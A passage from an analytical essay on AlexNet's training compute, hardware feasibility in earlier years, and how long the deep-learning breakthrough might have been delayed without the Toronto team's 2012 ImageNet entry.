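| Convolutional 2 | 186,624 | 1,200 | 224 million |
| Convolutional 3 | 64,896 | 2,304 | 150 million |
| Convolutional 4 | 64,896 | 1,728 | 112 million |
| Convolutional 5 | 43,264 | 1,728 | 75 million |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 38 million |
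| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| Output | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4 million |
| All layers | 659,272 | | 724 million |

AlexNet needs about 1.45 billion FLOP to label one image, counting each multiplication and each addition as a separate operation. The convolutional layers perform 92% of these operations with about 4% of the weights, because they apply every filter at hundreds or thousands of positions.

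Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per image, for a reason that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. After the network has processed an image, backpropagation works out how the error changes with each layer's weights and how it changes with each layer's inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as processing the image did. The first layer needs only one of them, since nobody adjusts the pixels, but this lowers the total by just 5%. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes, the count is

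1.45 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The exact number of training images, 1,281,167, would give 5.0 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of how much computation well-known AI systems needed, also gets 4.7 × 10¹⁷ by counting operations.

The training time provides a check. A GTX 580 has a top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, so in five and a half days two of them could in theory do

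2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 × 86,400 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

AlexNet's training therefore used about 31% of what the cards could do. This is believable, because Epoch AI measured between 30% and 75% for convolutional networks on single GPUs, and Krizhevsky's two cards also had to spend time exchanging data. OpenAI assumed 33% and estimated that the training took 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI aims only to be within a factor of two or three in such estimates, but this one is more reliable than most because AlexNet's layer sizes were published.

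### The same run on older machines

The two GTX 580s ran at 31% of their top speed, or just under a trillion FLOP/s. The table shows how long one AlexNet run would have taken on older machines. The graphics card prices exclude the rest of the computer.

| Machine | Assumed speed, FLOP/s | Time for one run | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation, late 1990s | 100 million | 149 years | |
| ASCI Red supercomputer, 1997 | 1.34 trillion | 4 days | $55 million |
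| University cluster, 2000 | 150 billion | 36 days | $150,913 |
| Two GeForce 8800 GTX cards, late 2006 | 216 billion | 25 days | $1,198 |
| Two GTX 580 cards, late 2010 | 990 billion | 5.5 days | about $1,000 |

The workstation's speed is an assumption, but it can be checked against ASCI Red, a supercomputer that Intel built from more than 9,000 Pentium Pros, the same chips it sold for workstations. According to *TFLOPS performance*, a paper on the machine, each chip could do at most 200 million FLOP/s. On the standard benchmark for supercomputers, the chips averaged 146 million each. At that speed, a single chip would have needed a century to train AlexNet.

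The four-day estimate for ASCI Red uses the benchmark result of 1,338 billion FLOP/s in *ASCI Red*, from TOP500's ranking of the world's fastest computers. That speed is optimistic for a neural network. The benchmark solves a single system of equations, here with 235,000 unknowns, which is large enough to keep every processor busy. AlexNet trained on 128 images at a time, so about seventy processors would have had to share each image and keep exchanging results. At 17% of the machine's theoretical top speed, the share OpenAI usually assumes for ordinary processors, one training run would have taken about 17 days. Memory would have been sufficient, since TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives the total as 1,212 gigabytes, nearly five times the size of the contest's uncompressed training images.

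The cluster of 2000 is more informative, because a university group built it partly to train large neural networks. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019) describes how the machine linked ordinary Pentium III computers and sustained about 150 billion FLOP/s while training a network. The group intended it for networks with millions of weights and about as many training examples, for tasks such as recognising speech and faces. So twelve years before AlexNet, a university had a machine that cost about as much as a house and could do AlexNet's arithmetic in five weeks.

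The difficulty with such a cluster was communication. When many computers train one network on different images, they must combine their results after every step. AlexNet has 60 million parameters, so each set of results takes up 240 megabytes. Sending that over a 100-megabit network connection takes 19 seconds, which adds up to about six months over the roughly 840,000 steps of training. Processing ten times as many images per step would cut this to under three weeks, but the group would then have had to test whether the network still learned as well with a tenth as many steps.

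Two graphics cards in one computer avoid most of this problem. The Tech Report reviewed the GeForce 8800 GTX in late 2006 and listed 128 small processors running at 1.35 billion cycles per second, or 345.6 billion FLOP/s at two operations per cycle. TechPowerUp gives the same speed, and 518.4 billion FLOP/s for calculations that can use an extra multiplication in each cycle. At that higher speed, AlexNet would have taken about 17 days instead of 25.

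Each 8800 GTX had 768 megabytes of memory, a quarter as much as each of the Toronto team's cards. During training, a program like AlexNet's stores three numbers for each weight (the weight itself, the slope of the error and a running average of past changes). These take up about 720 megabytes, or 360 on each of two cards. Most of the remaining memory holds the neurons' outputs for the images in the current step. A team in 2007 could have reduced that part by using 32 or 64 images per step instead of 128, so the network would probably have fitted with little room to spare and trained somewhat more slowly.

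### What a dollar bought

At the speeds in the table, a dollar bought about 24,000 FLOP/s on ASCI Red in 1997, a million on the university cluster in 2000, 180 million on the graphics cards of 2006 and a billion on those of 2010. The first two figures include the cost of complete computers and their networks, while the last two include only the graphics cards, so the real improvement was smaller.

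At launch prices, the GTX 580 graphics card offered 5.5 times as much peak speed per dollar as the 8800 GTX had four years earlier, so speed per dollar doubled about every twenty months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* puts the GTX 580 at around $300 rather than its launch price of $500, which would make the gain ninefold.

Graphics cards improved quickly but steadily between 2006 and 2010. The switch from clusters to graphics cards was a bigger change. For a group that could write the software, it cut the equipment cost of an AlexNet-sized run from about $150,000 to a few thousand dollars.

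### How much computation researchers actually used

Epoch AI has compiled estimates of the computation used to train hundreds of systems since 1950. The estimates show that neural network researchers had mostly used far less computation than they could have.

| System | Year | Training computation, FLOP | Compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digit reader from LeCun's group | 1998 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 1/168,000 |
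| Neural language model, Montreal | 2000 | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1/75 |
| Google's two language models | 2007 | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 and 3 times |
| Bonn network for photographs | 2009 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1/140 |
| IDSIA's group of digit networks | 2011 | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1/9 |
| IDSIA network for nerve cell membranes | 2012 | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | about the same |
| Google's YouTube network | 2012 | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 times |

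The amount of computation AlexNet used was not unusual in 2012. IDSIA's network for finding nerve cell membranes used as much, on four GPUs, and Google's network used slightly more. Google had already used more computation than AlexNet for each of its 2007 language models. Those models were not neural networks and mainly counted how often sequences of words occurred, but they show that a company would pay for this much computing five years before AlexNet if it expected a useful result.

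OpenAI found that from 1959 to 2012, the computation used for prominent results doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. After 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months. Estimates of when a network of AlexNet's size was due, based on the older trend, depend almost entirely on the starting point. The trend reaches AlexNet's total computation in spring 2013, a few months after the contest, if it starts from the Montreal language model of 2000, but not until 2033 if it starts from LeNet-5.

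AlexNet also used far less computing power than the chips of its time could have provided. In Epoch AI's simulation, 16 million GTX 580s working together could have trained a network with 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. That is comparable to GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The cards would have cost about $5 billion, which nobody would have paid in 2012, but this extreme example shows that whether there was enough computing power depends on the budget.

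### One run was never enough

A team able to complete only one run would almost certainly have failed. Hsu recounts that Krizhevsky adjusted and retrained the network for a year. If his computer was always busy, it could have completed at most 66 full runs in that time. In a year, two 8800 GTX cards could have completed 14 runs, and the university cluster of 2000 about ten. The contest entry with five networks would have taken the 8800 GTX cards another four months.

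Smaller experiments let a team test many ideas before it commits to a full run. The CIFAR-10 networks that took 90 minutes on a GTX 580 would have taken about seven hours on an 8800 GTX, which still allows three experiments a day. But some problems appear only with the full dataset. The Toronto team could not have learned from CIFAR-10 how badly a network with 60 million parameters would overfit on ImageNet.

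The 25-day estimate assumes that someone in 2007 could have written a GPU program that used the hardware as efficiently as Krizhevsky's did. CUDA had only just come out, and an early program might well have reached only 10% of the cards' top speed, the share Epoch AI quotes for people who don't try hard to optimise. At that speed, one run would have taken eleven weeks.

Krizhevsky's method of passing data between GPUs also relied on newer hardware. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that GPUs of the time could read and write each other's memory directly. GPUs from 2006 had to exchange data through the computer's main memory.

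### A smaller network might have won

On the other hand, AlexNet won by a wide margin. A single AlexNet network had an error of 18.2%, against the runner-up's 26.2%, so a team with less computing power could have had an error several points higher and still won.

The Toronto team's comparison with a one-card network suggests how much accuracy AlexNet would have lost with less computing power. The one-card network had half as many filters in the first four convolutional layers. By the same count as before, it needed about 54% of AlexNet's arithmetic, and its top-5 error was only 1.2 points higher. The training times are consistent with this figure, since the smaller network took slightly longer on one card than AlexNet did on two. Removing a whole layer was less efficient. Leaving out the fourth convolutional layer, for example, would save only about 15% of the arithmetic and raise top-1 error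 by about two points, compared with 1.7 for halving the filters.

A team could also have stopped training after 62 passes. By then, the version of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained was only 0.3 points short of its final accuracy. Together, the two changes would leave 37% of the original computation and, if the losses in accuracy add up, an error of about 19.7%. This smaller network would still have beaten the runner-up by more than six points. Not counting communication, two 8800 GTX cards could have trained it in nine or ten days, and the cluster of 2000 in about two weeks.

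If every halving of the computation had added another 1.2 points of error, a network with about a hundredth of AlexNet's computation would have tied with the runner-up. But each halving probably adds more error than the one before. If it added 1.5 times as much, the tie would come at about a tenth of AlexNet's computation. Both figures are guesses, because the Toronto paper includes no test of such small networks.

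Some evidence suggests that the margin would have shrunk quickly. The group had tested dropout on an earlier ImageNet network, which trained for four days on a single GTX 580. OpenAI counts that training as 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 39% of AlexNet's total. The network's top-1 error was 42.4%, only 3.3 points better than the best hand-designed system. It used nearly the same computation as the reduced AlexNet above but had a much smaller lead, because the team had not yet worked out the rest of the design. A team with slow machines would have had fewer chances to improve its design, and would more likely have ended up with a network like this one.

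AlexNet's winning margin is a reason to move the earliest date for winning the contest to several years earlier. A narrow win would have persuaded fewer people, though, so the earliest date for changing the field should move by less. About a third of AlexNet's computation seems a reasonable minimum for a result that sceptics would have had to take seriously.

### What later methods would have saved

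With the best methods of 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If chip performance doubles every two years, that saving equals eleven years of hardware progress. The university cluster of 2000 could have done the arithmetic in about 20 hours, and two 8800 GTX cards could have done it in 14 hours. A single workstation of the late 1990s would still have needed more than three years. Finishing within a month takes about 4 billion FLOP/s, which ordinary computers probably reached in the second half of the 2000s, around when GPUs became easy to program anyway.

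GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. The GTX 580 was 4.6 times as fast as the 8800 GTX, released four years earlier. Two years of research on network design after AlexNet therefore reduced training time about as much as those four years of progress in graphics cards. A student who knew the methods of 2014 could have matched AlexNet on the cards of 2006 in six days.

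But nobody knew them, and a researcher could not easily have adopted just one. According to Hernandez and Brown, batch normalisation alone let one later network reach its original accuracy with 14 times less computation. A ShuffleNet they tried to train without it did not learn at all. They also found that AlexNet was about the right size for its accuracy, so simply resizing it would not have reduced the computation needed for the same score. The 44-fold saving is therefore a poor guide to when AlexNet became feasible.

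### Dates for a laboratory, a company and a student

A reasonable test is whether a machine could finish one run in about five weeks or, for a serious project, about twenty runs in a year. Considering computing power alone, machines could first meet these standards with the methods of 2012 on roughly the following dates.

| Who | One full run | A year of development |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | 1997 | 1997 |
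| Company | about 2000 | between 2000 and 2007 |
| Graduate student | 2007 | 2009 or 2010 |

The laboratory's date is the most certain, because ASCI Red would have passed both tests even at 17% of its top speed. The company's date is the least certain. Although a firm could have bought a cluster two or three times as large as the university's in 2000 for less than half a million dollars, it would have had to solve the communication problem. By 2007 Google was using up to 1,500 machines for a single language model, so computing power was clearly not an obstacle there.

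The date when a student would have had enough computing power depends on how small a network would have been sufficient. If the network needed as much computation as AlexNet, the graphics cards of 2006 were too slow for a year of trial and error. DanNet's speed on different cards suggests that two GTX 285s would have needed two to three weeks per run in 2009, which is just about workable. If a third of the computation was enough, a student could have done nearly forty runs in a year on two 8800 GTX cards, which moves the date back to 2007.

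### Why the owners of faster machines did not try

The American government paid for ASCI Red to simulate nuclear weapons, so that it could maintain its stockpile without underground tests. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* gives the price as $55 million, and the machine ran for about nine years. Spread evenly over that time, the price comes to nearly $17,000 a day before electricity and staff, so one AlexNet run at benchmark speed would have used about $70,000 of machine time. A year of development like Krizhevsky's would have taken the whole computer for about nine months. No laboratory director would have agreed to that for a method that most vision researchers distrusted, and there is no sign that anyone asked.

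Companies had fewer competing duties but little reason to spend the money on recognising objects. Google used its machines in 2007 for language models, where more text reliably gave better results. Microsoft was running convolutional networks on GPUs in 2006, but used them to read documents. When Google trained an enormous image network in 2011, it used thousands of ordinary processor cores. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) later reported that three computers with GPUs could train a network of a billion parameters in a couple of days. A small group with GPUs and good software could therefore do much the same work as a company with far more hardware.

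Lack of interest explains the case of the university group with the cluster least well, because the group wanted to train very large networks and had built a machine that could do it. But it didn't have enough data, since nothing like ImageNet existed in 2000.

A shortage of data also removes most of the need for computing power. Training computation grows in proportion to the number of images, so ninety passes through 50,000 photographs, the number in CIFAR-10, would have taken two 8800 GTX cards about a day. More passes would not have helped much, because a large network soon memorises so small a set. Before 2009, neural network researchers who worked on photographs could therefore train about as large a network as their data justified on machines they could afford. They would have wanted a month of computing only if they had a million pictures and believed that deep networks were failing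 for lack of scale, not because backpropagation could not train them.

From 2009 the ImageNet pictures were available, and a small laboratory could get enough computing power to train on them. Scherer and Behnke at Bonn already had computers with eight GPUs each that year. In principle, eight GPUs of that generation could have trained a network of AlexNet's size in less than a week, if someone had written a program to divide the work among them.

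## What would have happened without the Toronto entry?

Without the Toronto entry, another deep convolutional network would probably have won the ImageNet contest in 2013 or 2014. This assumes that Krizhevsky and Sutskever did not enter in 2012 but that everything else up to that autumn, including the work of Hinton's laboratory, stayed the same.

### How the entry came about

The project was Sutskever's idea, and neither of his colleagues wanted to do it at first. In Fridman's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview, Sutskever dates the idea to about 2010 or 2011. James Martens, another Toronto student, had just trained a ten-layer network from random starting weights, without pretraining. Martens used Hessian-free optimisation, a training method that uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. Sutskever also argued from biology that ten layers of artificial neurons should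 be enough to recognise objects, provided that the network was large and had plenty of labelled examples. People can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, and a neuron can fire only about ten times in that period.

Sutskever was not very worried about overfitting, because he expected altered copies of the photographs to prevent it. He mainly doubted whether there was enough computing power "to get a very convincing result". Then Krizhevsky wrote very fast GPU code for convolutional networks, and Sutskever decided that they should try ImageNet.

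In Mitchell's podcast series *Machine Learning*, Hinton admits that he didn't really want to work on ImageNet. In a 2023 conversation with Fei-Fei Li, transcribed in Coconote's *Insights from Radical AI Founders Event*, he said this was because it was "an awful lot of data". Krizhevsky was not interested either, but he eventually agreed after Sutskever shrank the photographs and formatted them for Krizhevsky's program. Hinton bought the two graphics cards and suggested rectified units, random patches and dropout.

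These are the winners' own memories, told years later. But Hinton's version makes him look less far-sighted than he could have claimed to be, which is some reason to believe it. On his account, the entry depended on one student's persistence and could easily not have happened. That does not mean another team would have taken long to do the same. If preparing the data was enough to win over a reluctant programmer, a similar project could have started just as casually elsewhere.

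### The conversation with Malik

Malik likes to think that he helped inspire AlexNet by advising Hinton to use real-world datasets. But Hinton told Li that before he called Malik, the team had already tried its network on an earlier contest's images and knew it would win. He feared that vision researchers would respond by calling ImageNet a bad dataset, so he asked Malik to agree in advance that success on it would count. Malik proposed other datasets before he agreed.

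Hinton and Malik both remember the conversation, but Malik does not claim in his published account that he suggested ImageNet in particular. If Hinton is right about the timing, the call cannot have inspired the project. Sutskever traces the project to Martens's network and Krizhevsky's code, which would explain it without the call.

The call may have mattered more for how people received the result. Li remembers people at the Florence workshop loudly attacking ImageNet itself. Without a leading sceptic's prior agreement, a different team with the same score might have had to argue about the dataset for longer.

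### Who else could have done it?

Few groups had the right skills. In KDnuggets' *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (2014), LeCun credits the revival of convolutional networks to his own group at New York University, the groups of Hinton, Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio, and IDSIA and NEC. His list doesn't include large, famous departments such as Berkeley's. Hinton recalls that after he gave a talk there in about 2013, a graduate student told him it was the first talk on neural networks the student had heard in four years at Berkeley.

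According to Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Bengio said he had to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, because they feared that conferences would reject their papers.

Four groups outside Toronto had the best chance of being next.

| Group | Main strength in 2012 | Main obstacle | Link to Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
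| NYU | convolutional networks for photographs | attention on learning without labels | close |
| IDSIA | fast GPU code, four contest wins | no sign of interest in ImageNet | slight |
| Google | ImageNet experience, vast computing power | a less accurate design | close |
| Microsoft | deep networks for speech | vision work limited mainly to documents | close, through speech |

LeCun's group at NYU knew convolutional networks best. In his interview for Mitchell's *Machine Learning*, LeCun describes a network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. It was trained on only about two thousand images, but it matched the best published accuracy and ran fifty times as fast as its nearest competitor. The group submitted the work in 2011 to CVPR, the leading vision conference, and all three reviewers were very negative. One reviewer asked why anyone would learn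 features that people could design by hand. LeCun wrote to the organisers that he would tell his students not to bother submitting there again.

The group was therefore turning away from the vision researchers it would have needed to convince. It was also busy with learning from unlabelled data. LeCun says that he, Hinton, Bengio and Ng were "all obsessed" with this because they believed that very deep networks needed pretraining. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* quotes him as saying that the NYU group concentrated on sparse autoencoders, the general kind of network that Google trained on YouTube frames. In his account of these years, LeCun mentions the pixel-labelling paper but no plan for an ImageNet entry.

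The most important thing the candidates had in common was probably this belief in pretraining. It had spread through workshops and a Canadian research programme that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun helped to run. Ng worked on Google's enormous neural network trained on YouTube images, which was built around pretraining. Several groups were making the same mistake at the same time, so their chances of success were not independent.

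Cireşan's group at IDSIA had shown in 2010 that plain backpropagation could train a deep network. By 2012 it had used as much computation to identify nerve cell membranes in images as the Toronto team used on ImageNet. Of the groups that might have made the breakthrough instead, it owed the least to Hinton. But after the traffic-sign contest it moved on to medical images, and there is no first-hand evidence that it planned to try ImageNet.

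IDSIA might not have won easily if it had entered. DanNet did not use dropout, and without dropout the Toronto group's early ImageNet network was no better than hand-designed systems. Hinton now remembers dropout as having "helped about one percent", which would make it almost irrelevant to the result, but the figures from 2012 deserve more weight than his memory. The lack of dropout would hardly have been a problem for a team starting in autumn 2012, because the dropout paper had been public since July.

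Google had already trained a deep network on ImageNet, though with much lower accuracy, and had the resources to try again. Its researchers might have noticed that a smaller, better-designed convolutional network would work better. But they also had contact with Toronto, because Hinton spent the summer of 2012 at Google with Jeff Dean, who led the work on its training software. If the Toronto team had stayed out of the contest, Google might still have learned of the team's methods that summer, and a Google win in 2013 would then have been partly due to Toronto's work.

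Microsoft is a weaker candidate. Some of its employees could train large networks for speech, and others had run convolutional networks on GPUs as early as 2006, but these were separate projects years apart. Nobody has described a plan to combine the two for photographs.

The most likely replacement for the Toronto entry may have been another entry from Hinton's own lab a year later. If Krizhevsky had refused to take part in 2011, Sutskever would still have believed that the experiment was bound to succeed. The lab would still have had the GPU code and dropout, and another student, Volodymyr Mnih, had already trained a large network on aerial photographs.

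### Did it take Krizhevsky?

People close to the project give Krizhevsky's programming much of the credit. Hinton calls him "an absolutely wizard programmer" and believes that nobody had ever written better code for the purpose. LeCun, quoted in Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, says the efficient GPU program made the ImageNet result possible.

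A less gifted programmer would have taken longer, but probably not years longer. If a rival's code had run at half the speed, each training run would have taken eleven days instead of five and a half, and a group with a normal research budget could have made up the difference by buying a second computer. Several other groups had written GPU code for convolutional networks by 2011, so Krizhevsky's skill may have saved months. It helped even more by persuading Sutskever that the project was practical.

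Hinton has described the winning network as LeCun's convolutional nets "with a few extra tricks", according to the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*. That description is modest, and it implies that LeCun's group, or anyone else who knew such networks well, was close to building a similar one.

### How many years of progress was AlexNet worth?

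Another way to estimate the delay is to ask when hand-designed methods would have reached AlexNet's score. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was three, four or six years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on how error is measured. If that trend had continued, hand-designed methods would have matched AlexNet that many years later.

The logarithm and the reciprocal allow for the fact that each further point of error usually gets harder to remove.

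| Scale | Years of earlier progress in the jump | Years ahead of trend | When the old trend would reach 16.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3.9 | 3 | 2015 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 5.1 | 4 | 2016 |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 6.7 | 6 | 2018 |

AI Impacts was mainly looking for jumps worth more than ten years of progress, and AlexNet was not that large a jump on any scale. The dates in the last column are fragile because they rest on a trend from only two contests. Hand-designed methods made no progress in 2012, so they might not have reached 16.4% until much later, if at all.

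These dates would forecast the delay only if nobody else had entered a neural network in the meantime. How soon a rival would have done so depends on how many people were able and willing to try, and the error rates of hand-designed systems don't measure that.

### What the 2013 contest adds

Most of the 24 teams in the 2013 contest used deep convolutional networks, up from one entry the year before. Clarifai, a start-up founded by Matthew Zeiler, a former NYU doctoral student, won. Andrew Zisserman of Oxford, whom Hinton counts among his "most vigorous opponents", accepted the 2012 result and changed methods. Hinton admits to some irritation that after about a year Zisserman's group was making better networks than Toronto's.

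The dozen groups that followed had a great deal of help, so their results don't show that they had been on the verge of the same discovery. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* described the design in detail, including the size of every layer and the training settings, and the team made its GPU code public. Hsu notes that many later programs called "AlexNet" are recreations based on the paper, and that the museum released the original 2012 source code only in 2025. The followers also knew, as no one had in 2011, that a year of work on such a network would succeed.

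The 2013 entries do show that ability was not scarce. Oxford had finished third in 2012 with hand-designed features, and its researchers mastered the new method within months of deciding to learn it. Chips and data were evidently within reach of many laboratories. Before October 2012, the obstacle must have been largely that people did not expect the method to work or did not know how to make it work, and the AlexNet paper removed both difficulties.

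LeCun jokes that in 2012 CVPR would not accept a paper that used neural networks, and that by 2014 it would not accept one that didn't. The first half is an exaggeration, because CVPR published a neural network paper by Cireşan's group in 2012. But computer vision researchers did switch to neural networks in those years, too quickly for most of those who switched to have been preparing for it.

### An estimate of the delay

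Suppose that four groups could have produced a similar result after autumn 2012, and that each had about a 25% chance of doing so in any year. Together they would average one success a year. Under the Poisson model, the expected wait is then one year, and the chance that nobody succeeds within it is e^(−1), or 37%. (If each group's chance were exactly 25% over a full year, the chance of no success would be 0.75⁴, or 32%, and the expected wait about ten months.)

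The 25% is an assumption, and the answer changes a good deal with other reasonable ones.

| Assumption | Expected wait | Nobody in 1 year | Nobody in 2 years | Nobody in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups at 25% | 1.0 years | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| Two groups at 25% | 2.0 years | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| Four groups at 10% | 2.5 years | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| Four groups at 25%, with an even chance that a shared doubt stops them all for two years | 2.0 years | 68% | 57% | 21% |
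| Half a success expected in the first year, doubling every year | 1.3 years | 61% | 22% | 3% |

A doubt shared by all four groups makes it more likely that they are all delayed than separate doubts do, and the common belief in pretraining was a shared doubt. If each group independently had a 50% chance of spending two years on something else, the chance that none succeeded in those two years would be 42%. If a single doubt delayed either all four or none, that chance would be 57%, even though each group would be just as likely to be delayed.

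The record before AlexNet suggests that one success a year is too optimistic. Twenty months passed between the first DanNet report and the 2012 contest, and no group outside Toronto entered such a network. If groups outside Toronto had averaged one success a year, the chance of a gap that long would have been about 19%. At half that rate, it would have been 43%. Neither figure is low enough to rule out either rate, but the slower one fits better.

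By the end of 2012, though, the odds were improving. Dropout was public, Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had jointly published their speech results, and a Toronto student had led the winning team in Merck's contest. This all made it more reasonable to spend a year on a large network for photographs, so the last row of the table is probably closest to the truth. A group that started that winter could have been ready for the 2013 contest if it needed about as long as Krizhevsky did.

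Without AlexNet, however, the organisers might well have ended the contest after a third disappointing year. The University of Tokyo's ISI would have won in 2012 with an error of 26.2%, worse than the 2011 winner's, and the organisers were already asking whether to hold another contest in 2013. Li has said that the first two years' results did not excite her, and that she had decided not to travel to Florence but changed her mind when she heard about the Toronto entry. If the contest had ended, ImageNet would have remained available, and a team could still have published results on the 2010 test images, as the Toronto team did. But those results would have been easier to dismiss than AlexNet's, because they would not have been tested against hidden answers or in direct competition with established methods.

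Without the Toronto entry, a comparable result would most likely have come one to two years later. A delay of more than three years seems unlikely, with perhaps a one in ten chance.

Without the Toronto entry, the field's acceptance of deep learning could have been delayed longer than the result itself. A rival's first attempt might not have won by ten points. After winning the Turing Award, LeCun told Communications of the ACM that he would have expected deep learning to catch on more gradually than it did, and without Toronto it might have. An entry with an error of 22% in 2013 would have won the contest, but many vision researchers could have treated it as one more useful technique and waited another year or two before abandoning their own methods.

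In the same interview, LeCun said that no top research group was more than a couple of months ahead of another. He was describing a later period, when many groups worked on deep learning and could reproduce each other's results within days. In 2012 few groups did, and a method that worked well in Switzerland could go unused elsewhere for more than a year, so the delay without the Toronto entry could have been longer than a couple of months.

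### Does a replaceable discoverer mean a fixed date?

Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, draws a much larger conclusion from cases like this one. Its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written* argues that people discover technologies more than they choose them. It argues that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once, and that civilisations that developed separately arrived at many of the same techniques. It adds that societies find it hard to give up a technology that brings large economic or military advantages. Mechanize concludes that the full automation of work is inevitable and that people can only affect how soon it happens. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it sells tools for bringing automation about.

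AlexNet gives the argument some support, since it appeared within a few years of becoming practical and its makers were probably replaceable. Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, takes a similar view in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*. He gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, built Google's image search and Mechanical Turk, and developed GPUs and CUDA. In his account, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did the "final assembly". Karpathy cannot think of any single thing that would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years.

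But whether someone else would have assembled the parts is separate from when the parts became available. Write the date of the breakthrough as

date = latest of (data, chips, methods) + wait

Without the Toronto team, the wait between the parts becoming available and some group combining them would have been a year or two longer. A different history of chips or data would instead have changed when the parts became available, and would have done so for every group at once. If cheap programmable GPUs had come out three years later, NYU, IDSIA, Google and Toronto would all have been delayed, and might all have succeeded within a few months of one another in 2015. A historian in that world could easily conclude from such an impressive multiple discovery that 2015 was the inevitable date.

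GPUs could have arrived later, because neural networks had almost nothing to do with their development. In 2009 Hinton told an audience of about a thousand machine-learning researchers that Nvidia's cards would make their programs about thirty times as fast. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, and the company declined. Neural network researchers had cheap access to this much computing power because millions of people wanted better video games. With a smaller games market, or without Nvidia's decision to open its chips to other uses, the same hardware would have reached researchers later and cost more.

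A dataset like ImageNet could have been built as early as about 2007, but if Li had given up, a comparable one might not have existed until 2011–2013. Every group that could have replaced Toronto would have lacked it too.

A determinist can reply that these causes were replaceable too. Other companies made graphics chips, and other vision researchers were discovering paid online labelling. The formula slightly supports this reply, because only the last part to arrive affects the date. If ImageNet had come out in 2010 instead of 2009, the date of the breakthrough might not have changed, since few people were ready to use the dataset in its first year.

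However, some parts depended on others, so delays could also build up. Krizhevsky's fast tests on GPUs helped the Toronto group choose its design, so later chips would have delayed the methods too. The group also needed ImageNet to find out which methods worked on it. Each part was replaceable, so the breakthrough would probably have happened eventually, but if replacing one part took two years and replacing another took three, it would still have come several years later.

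The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a more careful version of determinism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He thinks scholars have mostly used the term to dismiss one another, and that both sides can be right at different scales. At a small scale, choices, accidents and social pressures shape how a technology develops. Over long periods and across whole societies, military and economic competition narrows the possibilities, because groups that adopt powerful technologies tend to outlast or outcompete those that don't, and others imitate them to survive.

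Dafoe's mechanism fits what companies did after the contest better than what they did before it. In December 2012, Microsoft, Google, DeepMind and Baidu bid against one another for a firm that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up only to sell their services. The three stopped the auction at $44 million because they wanted to work at Google. Competition spread the method very fast once its advantage was visible, but it had not led any of the four bidders to build a network like AlexNet first, even though Google and Microsoft had the money, staff and data. The mechanism therefore gives good reason to expect that deep learning would have dominated image recognition by 2020, but very little reason to expect the breakthrough in 2012.

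### What one to three years would have changed

Work on speech recognition would have gone ahead on time, because it didn't depend on the contest. Deep networks had already transformed the field, and by Hinton's account Google caught up with Apple's Siri in 2012, when it released its new recogniser on Android phones. Companies would have kept hiring speech researchers who knew how to train large networks.

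Without the Toronto entry, the large companies would have had less reason to see deep learning as a general method. Hinton says that they already knew it worked for speech, and that seeing it work for vision too convinced them it was not a trick for one field. LeCun also dates industry's wider interest to 2013 and the ImageNet result. Facebook approached him that summer and hired him at the end of the year to build a research laboratory. His conditions were that the laboratory would publish its work and that he could stay in New York and keep his university post. If the ImageNet result had come two years later, Facebook might have started later, hired someone else or accepted different terms.

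Careers would have changed more than the technology. Sutskever joined Google through the 2012 auction and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. A three-year delay would have moved the image-recognition breakthrough to that same year. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have existed in a similar form or who would have led its research. Such small differences can matter for a long time in a field with few leading laboratories.

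The technical delay would probably have shrunk over time, because graphics cards were improving for games anyway. If speed per dollar had kept doubling about every twenty months, a team starting two years later would have had cards 2.3 times as fast for the same money and could have trained AlexNet in about two and a half days. A team starting three years later would have needed just over a day and a half. Latecomers could therefore have tested ideas faster than Krizhevsky did and made up part of the lost time.

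Researchers could not have made up all the lost time. Batch normalisation and the much deeper networks of 2014 and 2015 came after AlexNet had drawn hundreds of new people into the field, and faster chips would not have brought them in any sooner. If the breakthrough had come two years later, image recognition might still have been a year behind at the end of the decade.
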